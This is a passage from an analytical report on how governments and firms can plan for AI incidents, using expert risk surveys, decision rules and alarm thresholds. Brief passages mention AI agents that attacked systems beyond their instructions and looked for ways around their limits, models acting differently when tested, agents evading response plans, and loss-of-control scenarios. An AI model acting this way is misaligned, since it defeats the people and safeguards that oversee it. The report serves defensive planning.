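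Under "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The estimates were highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Both fell to about 12% when experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The survey left experts to imagine the measures, so the difference does not show the benefit of any particular plan.

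Planners cannot add up these percentages. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if they always happened together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they point out that the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone design a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

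The published confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of such experts, not how close that opinion is to the truth. Some participants had nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its risks. The experts also rated only their own specialities, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters.

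The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. It asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. They most often expected it to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

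Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a higher probability over a similar period, even though its threshold for deaths was far higher. Part of the gap may come from harms such as the loss of democracy, which only the Delphi survey counted. The rest probably reflects who answered and how the organisers worded the question. Planners should therefore take the two surveys as evidence that informed people take the risk seriously, but should not treat either percentage as a measured rate.

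The institute asked experts to estimate the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. The median estimate was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Having both estimates is more useful to a planner than having a single average, because the planner can see how fast AI is advancing and shift from one towards the other.

More discussion would not necessarily produce one firm number. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

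### Models of AI-enabled cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to build such estimates from parts. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each model, the expected yearly loss is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attacks each one attempts, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself the product of the conditional probabilities of each step, such as getting into the network and moving through it.

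The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who get little or no help from AI. They then asked how it would change if the attackers had an AI system able to solve a test problem, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in real software, and repeated the question for harder and harder problems. When a better model appears, planners can check which problems it solves and look up the matching estimate, without running a new survey.

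Small gains at each step of an attack can produce a large gain overall. If an attack has six steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all six roughly triples, from 1.6% to 4.7%.

Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, used the IDEA protocol to estimate the factors for ransomware attacks on small companies, each making 50 estimates per round. They agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities, such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the test problems got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

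Murray and colleagues had a language model play five imaginary experts so that they could cover all nine models. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of some quantities were up to 70% lower. The human and simulated experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. For two of the nine attacks, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI systems of late 2025 had reduced the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the language model, which predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers and often gave narrower ranges than the baseline.

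Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. That seems right, and the models are more useful for showing where experts disagree. The nine models also cover only people who misuse AI, so none would have included the July attack, in which no human chose the target.

### What test runs can supply

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can provide something closer to a frequency. Testers can repeatedly put the same model into the same simulated network and count how often it attacks a system outside its instructions. The institute's 2026 test runs can therefore help estimate the probabilities of individual branches of an event tree.

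Suppose a model makes such an attack in 30 of 100 runs. That result is consistent with a true rate of about 21% to 40%, and it applies only to that model, task, network and set of safeguards. Testers sometimes switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, which may make the rate much higher than in normal use. A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

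Test runs cannot show the yearly rate of new incidents, because that depends on how many agents companies use, what access they give them and how often the agents get a similar opportunity. Simulations also cannot show how quickly real staff would notice an incident.

If testers run the agent 100 times and see no attack, the 95% upper bound on the probability of an attack is still about 3% per run. At that upper limit, a million runs by companies in similar conditions would produce about 30,000 attacks. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without an attack to lower the bound to 0.1%, and even those would show little about other tasks.

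### The case for leaving the numbers out

Critics who want to keep such probabilities out of planning can argue as follows:

1. A probability should guide a plan only if it rests on a record of similar events or on experts whose judgments are reliable.
2. Unprecedented AI incidents have no reference class, meaning no group of similar past cases in which to count outcomes.
3. Experts' estimates differ so widely that the pooled figure depends mainly on whom the organisers asked and how they did the averaging.
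4. When an opponent can react to a plan, the plan itself changes the probability.
5. Planners should therefore choose preparations by some method that needs no probabilities.

An unprecedented AI incident has no reference class as a whole, but its parts often do. For example, no AI system has caused a long payment outage, but payment operators have restored damaged records many times. Reference classes help least with an irreversible loss of control, because the decisive step has no good analogue.

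The spread among experts is a good reason not to rely on a single number, but a weaker reason to discard the estimates, because some decisions are the same across most of the range. A planner who refuses to give a probability still implicitly acts on one. An operator that declines to buy the $1 million offline copy is behaving as if the yearly chance of a long outage were below 0.5%, and writing that figure down would let someone challenge it. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs.

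### Opponents who react

The fourth premise comes from terrorism research. In 2011, Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued that expert estimates of the chance of an attack can mislead defenders, because attackers choose targets using information that defenders lack and may change targets after learning what defenders have protected.

Suppose a payment operator has a main site and a backup site, and an attack on either would succeed half the time. Experts think there is an 80% chance that an attacker would choose the main site, so the operator strengthens it until an attack there would succeed only 10% of the time. If the experts' estimate still holds, the overall chance that an attack succeeds falls from 50% to 18% (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5). But if the attacker finds out and switches to the backup site, the chance stays at 50%.

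The error is treating the 80% as fixed. Brown and Cox recommend that defenders instead ask how an attacker would respond to each possible defence. This may still involve probabilities, such as the chance that the attacker finds out about the defence. If that chance is 60%, and an attacker who does not find out chooses as before, the overall chance of success is about 37%.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their models. They mention a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. A plan based on restoring encrypted files would not help much against that group.

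The objection does not apply when an agent deletes records by mistake, because nobody is trying to defeat the plan. Agents like those in July fall between accidents and deliberate attacks. They were not hostile to Hugging Face, but they looked for ways around the limits placed on them, and agents that could read a response plan might find ways around it too.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

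Climate scientists had a similar argument in 2001. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, described 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions as equally sound and gave them no probabilities. The panel's next report used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected that policymakers need to know how likely the dangerous end of the range is. If experts did not tell them, he argued, they would make their own assumptions, probably worse ones. Readers who treat every temperature in that range as equally likely would conclude that warming has an 18% chance of exceeding 5°C. Readers who assume that the middle is most likely, with the chance falling steadily to zero at either end, would get 7%.

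Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, which are impossible for the coming century. They thought probabilities would give a false impression of knowledge, because emissions depend on how societies develop and what people choose.

As Schneider predicted, readers supplied their own probabilities. In the same year, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Grübler and Nakicenovic's reply is weak if it means that probabilities always require repeated events, since a probability can also express a degree of belief. It is stronger where the future depends on choices that the planner can influence. A government that can limit how much access banks give AI agents should compare the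 risk with and without the limit, instead of averaging the two by how likely it is to impose one.

Unweighted sets of AI scenarios have the same problem, because the number of scenarios of each kind acts as a hidden weight. If Mengesha and colleagues had eight scenarios in each of their four classes, cyber threats would make up 25% of the set. Splitting that class into attacks on banks and attacks on hospitals, with eight scenarios each, would raise their share to 40% without any new evidence about them. Planners who distrust probabilities can reduce this problem by trying several sets of weights and reporting which conclusions change.

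### Likelihood in the UK's risk assessment

A government that excludes all risks below a certain likelihood gives them a weight of zero. Mengesha and colleagues describe such a floor in the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, at once in 100,000 years. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which explains how officials score risks in the assessment's public version, gives no numerical minimum, although officials leave "highly unlikely extremes" out of their reasonable worst cases. They score malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, over two years and all others over five.

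The lowest of the guide's five likelihood bands covers any risk with less than a 0.2% chance of occurring in five years, or less than about once in 2,500 years. A risk expected once in 3,000 years therefore gets the same score as one expected once in 90,000 years. A band this wide is reasonable for a chart comparing 95 entries, but it is little help to someone deciding between two rare AI incidents.

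The two time periods make it hard to rate the likelihood of AI agents breaking into computers without instructions. Suppose such an incident has a 0.08% chance of happening each year. If officials class it as an accident, its five-year chance of 0.4% puts it in the second-lowest band. If they class it as a cyberattack, its two-year chance of 0.16% puts it in the lowest band.

The choice of experts could matter much more. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would fall in the second-highest band, 5–25%, along with a future pandemic, while the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.08% for a global catastrophe under slow progress would fall in the lowest. The two figures describe different events, so officials would have to define the AI incident before scoring it.

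For now, the government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change. Since it revised its method (UK Government, 2023), it has focused the register on acute risks, which are sudden events that may need an emergency response. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 chronic risks separately. The officials responsible for each acute risk must also show how chronic risks such as AI could make it worse. AI can therefore raise a cyberattack's score, but Mengesha and colleagues object that this approach leaves out sudden, hard-to-predict incidents that AI itself causes.

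The government published the *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the register's scores could not have reflected it. Officials will have to decide whether the next edition should include a separate acute AI risk.

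## Choosing preparations across many scenarios

Even if officials add an acute AI risk to the next register, they will still have to decide what to buy, whom to train and which legal powers to seek. They can use a set of scenarios to list possible preparations, but they will rarely be able to afford them all. They then need a rule for choosing, and two sensible rules can lead to different choices.

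### From scenarios to a list

A planner can go through each scenario step by step and list what responders would need to stop or limit the harm. The payment operator in the earlier examples has three scenarios. If one of its own agents deletes records, staff need an offline copy to restore from and someone with the authority to switch the agent off. If agents break in from outside, staff need the offline copy, clean replacement machines and a contact at the agents' developer who can end their runs. If the outside agents are running on hijacked machines, the developer can't help much, so staff need the offline copy, the clean machines and internet providers willing to cut off the hijacked ones.

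The offline copy appears on all three lists, the clean machines on two, and everything else on one. Counting appearances is a useful start, but it leaves out how much each item costs, how much it helps, and how the items depend on each other. For example, an offline copy achieves little if intruders delete the restored records the next day. It therefore makes more sense to compare whole plans.

### Three plans and four rules

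Suppose the operator can afford one of three plans. The specialised plan pays for very fast recovery of deleted records. The broad plan pays for offline copies, some spare machines and staff who can process payments by hand. The worst-case plan pays for a separate emergency network, which the operator would switch on only if intruders kept coming back. The table gives invented losses in millions of dollars, including the cost of the plan.

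| Plan | Deleted records | Break-in from outside | Agents on hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Broad | 35 | 50 | 60 |
| Worst-case | 60 | 70 | 20 |

A plan's expected loss is its average loss across the scenarios, weighted by the probability of each. Here the probabilities are the chances that the next serious incident will be of each kind. If they are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the specialised plan's expected loss is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 100 = 35.

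A planner who follows the minimax loss rule ignores the weights and picks the plan whose largest loss is smallest. The minimax regret rule does the same with regret, which is how much more a plan loses in a scenario than the best plan for that scenario would have lost. Against agents on hijacked machines, the broad plan loses 60 and the worst-case plan loses 20, so the broad plan's regret is 40.

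A plan is robust if its results are acceptable in most scenarios. The planner has to decide what counts as acceptable. In the table below, it is a loss of 60 or less.

| Measure | Specialised | Broad | Worst-case | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 35 | 40.5 | 58 | Specialised |
| Expected loss, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 52 | 44.5 | 55 | Broad |
| Largest loss | 100 | 60 | 70 | Broad |
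| Largest regret | 80 | 40 | 50 | Broad |
| Scenarios with an acceptable loss | 1 | 3 | 2 | Broad |

The specialised plan has a lower expected loss than the broad plan only if deleted records account for more than about 62% of serious incidents. How the remaining probability is divided doesn't matter, because the broad plan loses 40 less than the specialised plan in each of the other two scenarios. A planner choosing between these two plans therefore doesn't need three precise probabilities. The worst-case plan can have the lowest expected loss only if hijacked machines account for more than a third of incidents.

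*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness differently, as accepting slightly worse expected performance in return for much better performance in the worst cases. The broad plan also fits this definition. Under the first set of weights, switching to it from the specialised plan raises the expected loss by 5.5 but cuts the largest loss by 40.

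All three rules that ignore probabilities have weaknesses. The choice under minimax loss can depend entirely on one remote scenario. Suppose the planner adds a fourth scenario in which every plan fails, with losses of 300, 290 and 280. The worst-case plan now has the smallest maximum loss, so the planner would switch to that plan to reduce the loss by 10 in a disaster that may never happen.

Minimax regret avoids that mistake because the plans differ so little in the fourth scenario, but its result can depend on a plan that nobody wants. Suppose a consultant instead proposes a plan that loses nothing against hijacked machines and 120 in each of the other two scenarios. The operator would never choose this plan, but adding it raises the broad plan's largest regret to 60. The worst-case plan's largest regret stays at 50, so an operator using minimax regret would now choose the worst-case plan.

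A plan's robustness depends on how large a loss the operator can tolerate. If that limit were only 30, the broad plan would be acceptable in no scenario, and each of the other plans would be acceptable in one.

### Finding where a plan fails

Few planners have a table of known losses to start from. Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the US research organisation RAND, is meant for deep uncertainty, when people do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the analysis backward. Analysts usually predict the future first and then look for the best plan to suit it. In Robust Decision Making, they start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail:

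1. Decision-makers agree on their goals, the main uncertainties and one or more candidate plans.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and record how each plan performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure.
4. The decision-makers compare ways of dealing with those conditions, revise the plan and test it again.

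The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, had a 2005 plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases running to 2030. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

Most of those failures had the same explanation. The plan became very expensive only if three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The managers then asked what they had to do immediately and what they could put off. If they kept the plan's early steps but compared projected supply with demand every five years, and acted when the gap grew too large, the number of failures fell to about 30. Adding some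 early investment in recycling and in storing water for dry years reduced it to 25.

Almost all of the improvement came from the commitment to check and respond, but the model's results depend on the assumption that the agency would keep that commitment. Water shortages also develop over years, while the July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days. Someone planning for AI incidents can therefore count on much less improvement during an incident and has to prepare more beforehand.

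Lempert and colleagues' other example concerns an assumption about how a government would behave. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress debated renewing the programme in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the two most important were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, the programme saved taxpayers money. Planners for AI incidents may be making a similar assumption if they leave out the chance that a government will have to rescue a failed payment operator.

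The method needs a model that connects assumptions to consequences, but the model does not have to predict the future. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Water engineers understand rain and aquifers fairly well, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI agents would react as staff tried to remove them.

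The payment operator could still try a simple version, varying whether staff notice the intrusion within a day or a month, whether the agents return after staff remove them, and whether the spare machines are clean. That makes eight cases, few enough for a group to talk through in an afternoon. If the broad plan fails only when the agents return and the spare machines are infected, the operator could deal with that weakness by keeping some machines disconnected.

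### What to buy now and what can wait

The water managers' question about what they could put off has a mathematical form, called two-stage stochastic programming. In the first stage, planners decide what to do before they know which scenario will happen. In the second, they respond to the one that does. The aim is to choose a set of early purchases x that minimises

c(x) + Σ pₛ × Q(x, s)

Here c(x) is the cost of buying x now, pₛ is the probability of scenario s, and Q(x, s) is the cost of the best response still possible after s happens. This second-stage cost is lower when responders already have the right equipment.

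Suppose the payment operator might need replacement machines in the next four years, after which any it buys now would be obsolete. It estimates a 30% chance of needing 100 machines and a 10% chance of needing 300. A machine costs $10,000 now but $30,000 during a crisis, including the cost of the delay. If the operator buys none now, it can expect to spend $1.8 million later. Buying 300 now costs $3 million. Buying 100 now is the cheapest choice because it costs $1 million now and an expected $0.6 million later, for a total of $1.6 million.

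The operator can reach the same answer by considering each machine separately. Buying a machine early is worthwhile if the chance of needing it exceeds the current price divided by the later price, which is one in three here. The operator has a 40% chance of needing the first 100 machines but only a 10% chance of needing the other 200.

Researchers have studied this problem closely for disaster relief. In *Multi-stage Stochastic Programming Methods for Adaptive Disaster Relief Logistics Planning* (2022), the planner buys food, water, generators and other supplies and places them near the coast before a hurricane arrives. After landfall, the planner ships them to where people need them, which depends on the storm's strength and location. In *A Multi-stage Stochastic Programming Approach for Prepositioning of Relief Supplies*, Olanrewaju, Hu and Dong (2022) also account for supplies expiring.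 Their model includes the cost of storing goods and of removing them as they near their expiry date, and they illustrate it with a case study of the mainland United States.

Preparations for AI incidents can expire. A list of contacts at AI developers soon goes out of date, and staff trained on one generation of agents may not understand the next. Planners should include the cost of keeping a preparation current in its total cost.

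These models may need a very large number of scenarios to represent the uncertainty properly, which can make them hard to solve. *A Stochastic Lookahead Approach for Hurricane Relief Logistics Operations Planning under Uncertainty* (2020) reports good results from a smaller model that the planner solves again as time passes. That approach seems well suited to AI, where a list of scenarios for the next four years would probably be wrong within months.

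For the payment operator, the most important distinction is between what costs more during a crisis and what is unavailable by then at any price. The operator can still hire outside investigators after an attack, although they will charge more, but it cannot make an offline copy of records that an agent has already deleted. Governments face a similar limit with legal powers, since a parliament may need weeks to pass a law that officials need within hours.

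### A pilot of capability-based planning

Governments choose among broader preparations than a payment operator does. They can use capability-based planning, which means identifying the abilities they would need across many scenarios and developing those instead of a separate plan for each threat. Mengesha and colleagues, whose grid of scenarios appeared earlier, tried to do this for AI crises in their pilot.

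The team described each response capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off access to an AI system that is already in use. It listed 65 of them and set out to judge each one against 28 scenarios. The raters first answered three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
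- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because no realistic substitute exists?

They then used three-point scales to score how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would cause to others. A shutdown that stopped an attack but left hospitals without their software would score high on both. The raters wrote down their reasons before giving scores.

A complete set would have needed 65 × 28 = 1,820 assessments, each covering all five questions. The team ran short of time and rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, so the results rest on the judgment of very few people.

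The team then ranked the 13 capabilities under five rules, by the share of scenarios in which each capability met the rule's conditions.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it helps at least partly and does not cause severe harm to others |
| Decisive-only | it changes the course of the crisis and does not cause severe harm to others |
| Do-no-harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
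| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | it meets the load-bearing rule and the scenario threatens human survival |

Two forms of coordination, mobilising a government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could start on them before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions met in 4% of scenarios. Cutting off AI systems already in use met it in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

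The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five require a capability to help only "at least partly". A capability that helps a little in almost every scenario will do well under all four. The order changed under the fifth rule, which required more help. A government that wants to know whether its priorities depend on its strategy would learn more from rules that differ in how much help they require.

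Coordination may still be a sensible place to start because it costs little. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check their existing relationships with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. They describe both steps as relatively budget-neutral. But none of the ratings measures financial cost, so a government could not use the ranking to choose between a phone list and a national stockpile of computers.

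### When one missing capability is enough to fail

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that one missing capability could make the whole response fail, and that a government with only some of the necessary capabilities might effectively have nothing. Biological scenarios needed far fewer, and one scenario, about a race to build the most advanced AI, needed none.

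If a response needs all 12 of its capabilities, each has a 90% chance of working, and failures are independent, the response has about a 28% chance of success. Raising that to 90% would require each capability to work about 99% of the time.

The result also shows a problem with ranking capabilities one by one. A government that bought only the top three would respond better in many scenarios but might still be unable to contain a loss of control. The 12 capabilities are better treated as a package, with one total price and one estimate of what they would achieve together. Some would also be useful in other scenarios, which lowers the additional cost of completing the package.

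The figure of 12 is not reliable enough to base a budget on. The raters could only call a capability necessary or unnecessary, but in a real crisis a government with 11 of the 12 might still save many lives. They were also judging actions that no government has ever taken. However, the team did not rate the other 52 capabilities, some of which may also be necessary.

Other results from the pilot may help planners decide which preparations to make early. The raters thought that a government would need specific preparation for all but one of the 13. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments can handle part of a biological or cyber crisis with existing institutions.

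Four of the 13 capabilities were needed only in scenarios that threatened human survival. These were the abilities to contain computing power, AI models, systems in use and infrastructure. This gives a government a short list to cost if it wants to prepare for the worst cases, although the team had not finished grading the cyber scenarios by severity.

Mengesha and colleagues say they hold the specific ranking "lightly". They add that the method ranks priorities but does not allocate money, assumes a generally competent government, and does not specify when to invest. Those cautions seem right. The pilot shows that a small team can build such a table, and its most useful finding for planners is that capabilities may depend on one another. Planners should not rely on its ranking until more raters have taken part and the other 52 capabilities have been rated.

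### Do robust plans waste money?

A planner who trusts probabilities can object that the broad plan wastes money. Suppose deleted records account for 90% of serious incidents, break-ins for 7% and hijacked machines for 3%. The specialised plan then has an expected loss of 18.3 and the broad plan 36.8, yet the broad plan is still the better choice under both minimax rules. A government that made the same choice for dozens of hazards would spend heavily on unlikely cases, leaving less money for common ones. Over many separate decisions, a planner who minimises expected loss each time will probably lose less in total.

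According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), the philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not determine the probabilities, but recommends making a best guess and maximising expected value anyway.

The reply is that the weights are too unstable to support such a precise choice. A plan that is best under one set of weights may be disastrous under another that the evidence does not rule out. In the earlier example, specialists disagreed about how often agents would attack from hijacked machines. At the sceptics' rate, deleted records make up 82% of incidents and the specialised plan has the lower expected loss. At the higher rate, that share falls to 56% and the broad plan does better. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) notes that engineers and public planners already use strategies that do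 not depend on precise forecasts, such as robust design and contingency planning.

The probabilist can fairly reply to the example that disagreement among experts doesn't justify ignoring how credible each side is. A planner who trusts the sceptics four times as much as the others can weight the two rates accordingly, which gives an estimate that records are deleted in 75% of incidents, and would still choose the specialised plan.

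Robust plans may also appeal partly because the table understates some losses. If a loss of $100 million would bankrupt the operator and stop payments nationwide, the true loss might be $400 million. Using that figure raises the specialised plan's expected loss at the first set of weights from $35 million to $65 million, so planners who minimise expected loss would choose the broad plan without any special rule for disasters.

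Supporters of robustness also rely on unstated probabilities, since counting 120 failures in 200 model runs treats every run as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a serious worry for anyone who says probabilities are unavailable, though they think it may have an answer. They add that robust methods have no long-term record of success, because the policies chosen with them are too recent to judge.

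The evidence so far comes mostly from models. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compared expected-value, precautionary and robust approaches in a simple simulation of a lake that pollution could suddenly ruin. Robust strategies did better when the threshold for disaster was deeply uncertain. This gives some support for using robust strategies for AI incidents, which may also worsen suddenly past an unknown point. However, Lempert helped develop the method, and a lake is much simpler than an economy.

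Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience as a hedge without assigning probabilities to his scenarios. He describes four futures, ranging from one in which AI's benefits far exceed the costs of incidents to one in which the costs far exceed the benefits. Resilience helps in all four, and helps more as incidents become more severe and spread further. In his illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI late but suffers 5% lower costs eventually overtakes the leader.

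Jackson assumes the 5% advantage for illustration. In the future where costs slightly exceed benefits, the advantage turns a loss into a gain only if costs exceed benefits by less than about 5.3%. Resilience might help in every future and still cost too much to be worth buying, so a finance ministry would need to know what the advantage costs and how likely the worse futures are.

Planners can combine the two approaches by calculating each plan's expected loss under every set of weights they find credible, then looking for a plan that is acceptable under all of them. Suppose the operator considers both sets in the table credible and can accept an expected loss of up to 45. The broad plan meets this limit under both sets, with expected losses of 40.5 and 44.5. The specialised plan meets it only under the first set, and the worst-case plan meets it under neither.

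This compromise works only if planners rule out some weights. If they allow every possible set, one of those sets puts all the probability on agents attacking from hijacked machines. The highest expected loss of each plan is then its largest loss, so the method gives the same answer as minimax. A government deciding whether to pay for the four containment capabilities therefore has to consider how likely the worst scenarios are, but it may only need to know whether that probability is high enough to make the package worth its price.

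## When a plan should be triggered

A government that pays for the ability to cut off AI systems still has to decide when to use it. If officials wait until they are certain, the systems may already have done the damage, but if they act on every suspicion, they will keep interrupting useful services needlessly and people will stop taking officials seriously.

### What counts as a trigger

A trigger is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that activates a plan or one of its stages. For a payment operator, one trigger might be that an AI agent has changed payment records and staff can't identify its account within an hour. A duty manager can check this even overnight. "A serious AI threat" would not work as a trigger because two managers could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it qualifies.

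A forecast gives a probability but doesn't commit anyone to act. A warning sign, such as the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026, is evidence that danger may be growing. It becomes a trigger only if people have agreed beforehand what they will do when they see it.

AI developers also publish capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as tripwires because a company can commit to a response without predicting when it will need one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading companies' thresholds differ substantially. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm the model is expected to cause. Anthropic's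 policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Outsiders often can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold because the companies rely on internal tests.

A capability threshold is also defined by what a model could do. Crossing one is a good reason to review a contingency plan, but responders need other evidence that an attack has begun.

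### Weighing the cost of acting against the loss

The cost-loss rule shows how sure responders need to be before they act. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the event is real. If p is the probability that it is real, acting saves p × L on average. It is worth the cost when p × L > C, or:

p > C / L

Suppose the payment operator can disconnect all its AI agents for a day at a cost of 2 units, and that doing so would avoid a loss of 100 units in a real attack. The threshold for disconnecting them is then a 2 / 100, or 2%, probability of an attack. An operator that waited until an attack was more likely than not would usually act far too late.

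L is the loss that the precaution would avoid, not the total loss. If the agents have already done half the damage, disconnecting them avoids only 50 units of loss, and the threshold rises to 4%.

### How much an alarm proves

The operator's alarm detects 95% of real attacks and sounds falsely on 1% of days without one. The chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. Over a million days, the alarm would catch 95 of about 100 attacks and sound falsely on about 9,999 of the remaining 999,900 days. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms would be real, so one alarm raises the probability of an attack to about 0.9%, below the 2% threshold.

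Now suppose there is a second alarm that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first alarm's. Each alarm that sounds multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and two alarms raise them to about 0.9 to 1, which is a probability of 47%. The operator should then disconnect the agents.

The table shows the average yearly cost of three policies, assuming that the second alarm sounds in time to prevent the loss.

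| Policy | Cost of shutdowns | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shut down | 0 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Shut down whenever one particular alarm sounds | 7.37 | 0.18 | 7.55 |
| Shut down only when both alarms sound | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

An operator that shut down whenever a single alarm went off would do so almost four times a year and lose twice as much as an operator with no alarm.

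Real monitors can have the same problem. *RESCUE* (2026) studied monitors that raise an alarm when a robot controlled by an AI model seems likely to fail at its task. In the two main tests, the monitors caught 88% and 52% of failures. Acting on the alarms would have been worthwhile only if the monitors raised false alarms on at most 1.01% of successful runs in the first test and 0.45% in the second, but the actual rate was about 7% in both.

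### Starting with cheap measures

A single alarm can still justify a cheaper measure. Suppose the operator can let its agents read records but not change them, at a cost of 0.1 units, and that this would avoid 20 units of loss in a real attack. The threshold for this measure is 0.1 / 20, or 0.5%, so one alarm is enough. Disconnecting the agents would then avoid only the remaining 80 units, so the threshold for disconnecting them rises slightly, to 2.5%. If the second alarm sounds, the operator disconnects them.

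*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes three classes of response, in proportion to an incident's severity. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, gives some support for graded responses. Stopping every run the alarm flagged cut the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%, while handing those runs off avoided that loss.

Waiting for a second alarm is a mistake if it would come too late or the possible loss is very large. At a probability of 0.9%, a full shutdown is justified if it would avoid a loss of more than about 213 units. One alarm might therefore be enough to justify a shutdown if the feared event is an irreversible loss of control. But if the avoidable loss were 20,000 units, a shutdown would be justified at a probability of 0.01%, which is the chance of an attack on an ordinary day. Under this rule, the agents would then stay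 disconnected all the time, so the operator would need to reconsider using them at all rather than look for a better alarm.

### Alarms that share a cause

Two alarms are much weaker evidence if the same thing can set off both falsely. They might rely on the same faulty log or run on the same AI model, or a security team might forget to announce a drill. In the table below, each alarm still sounds falsely on 1% of days, but sometimes one cause sets off both.

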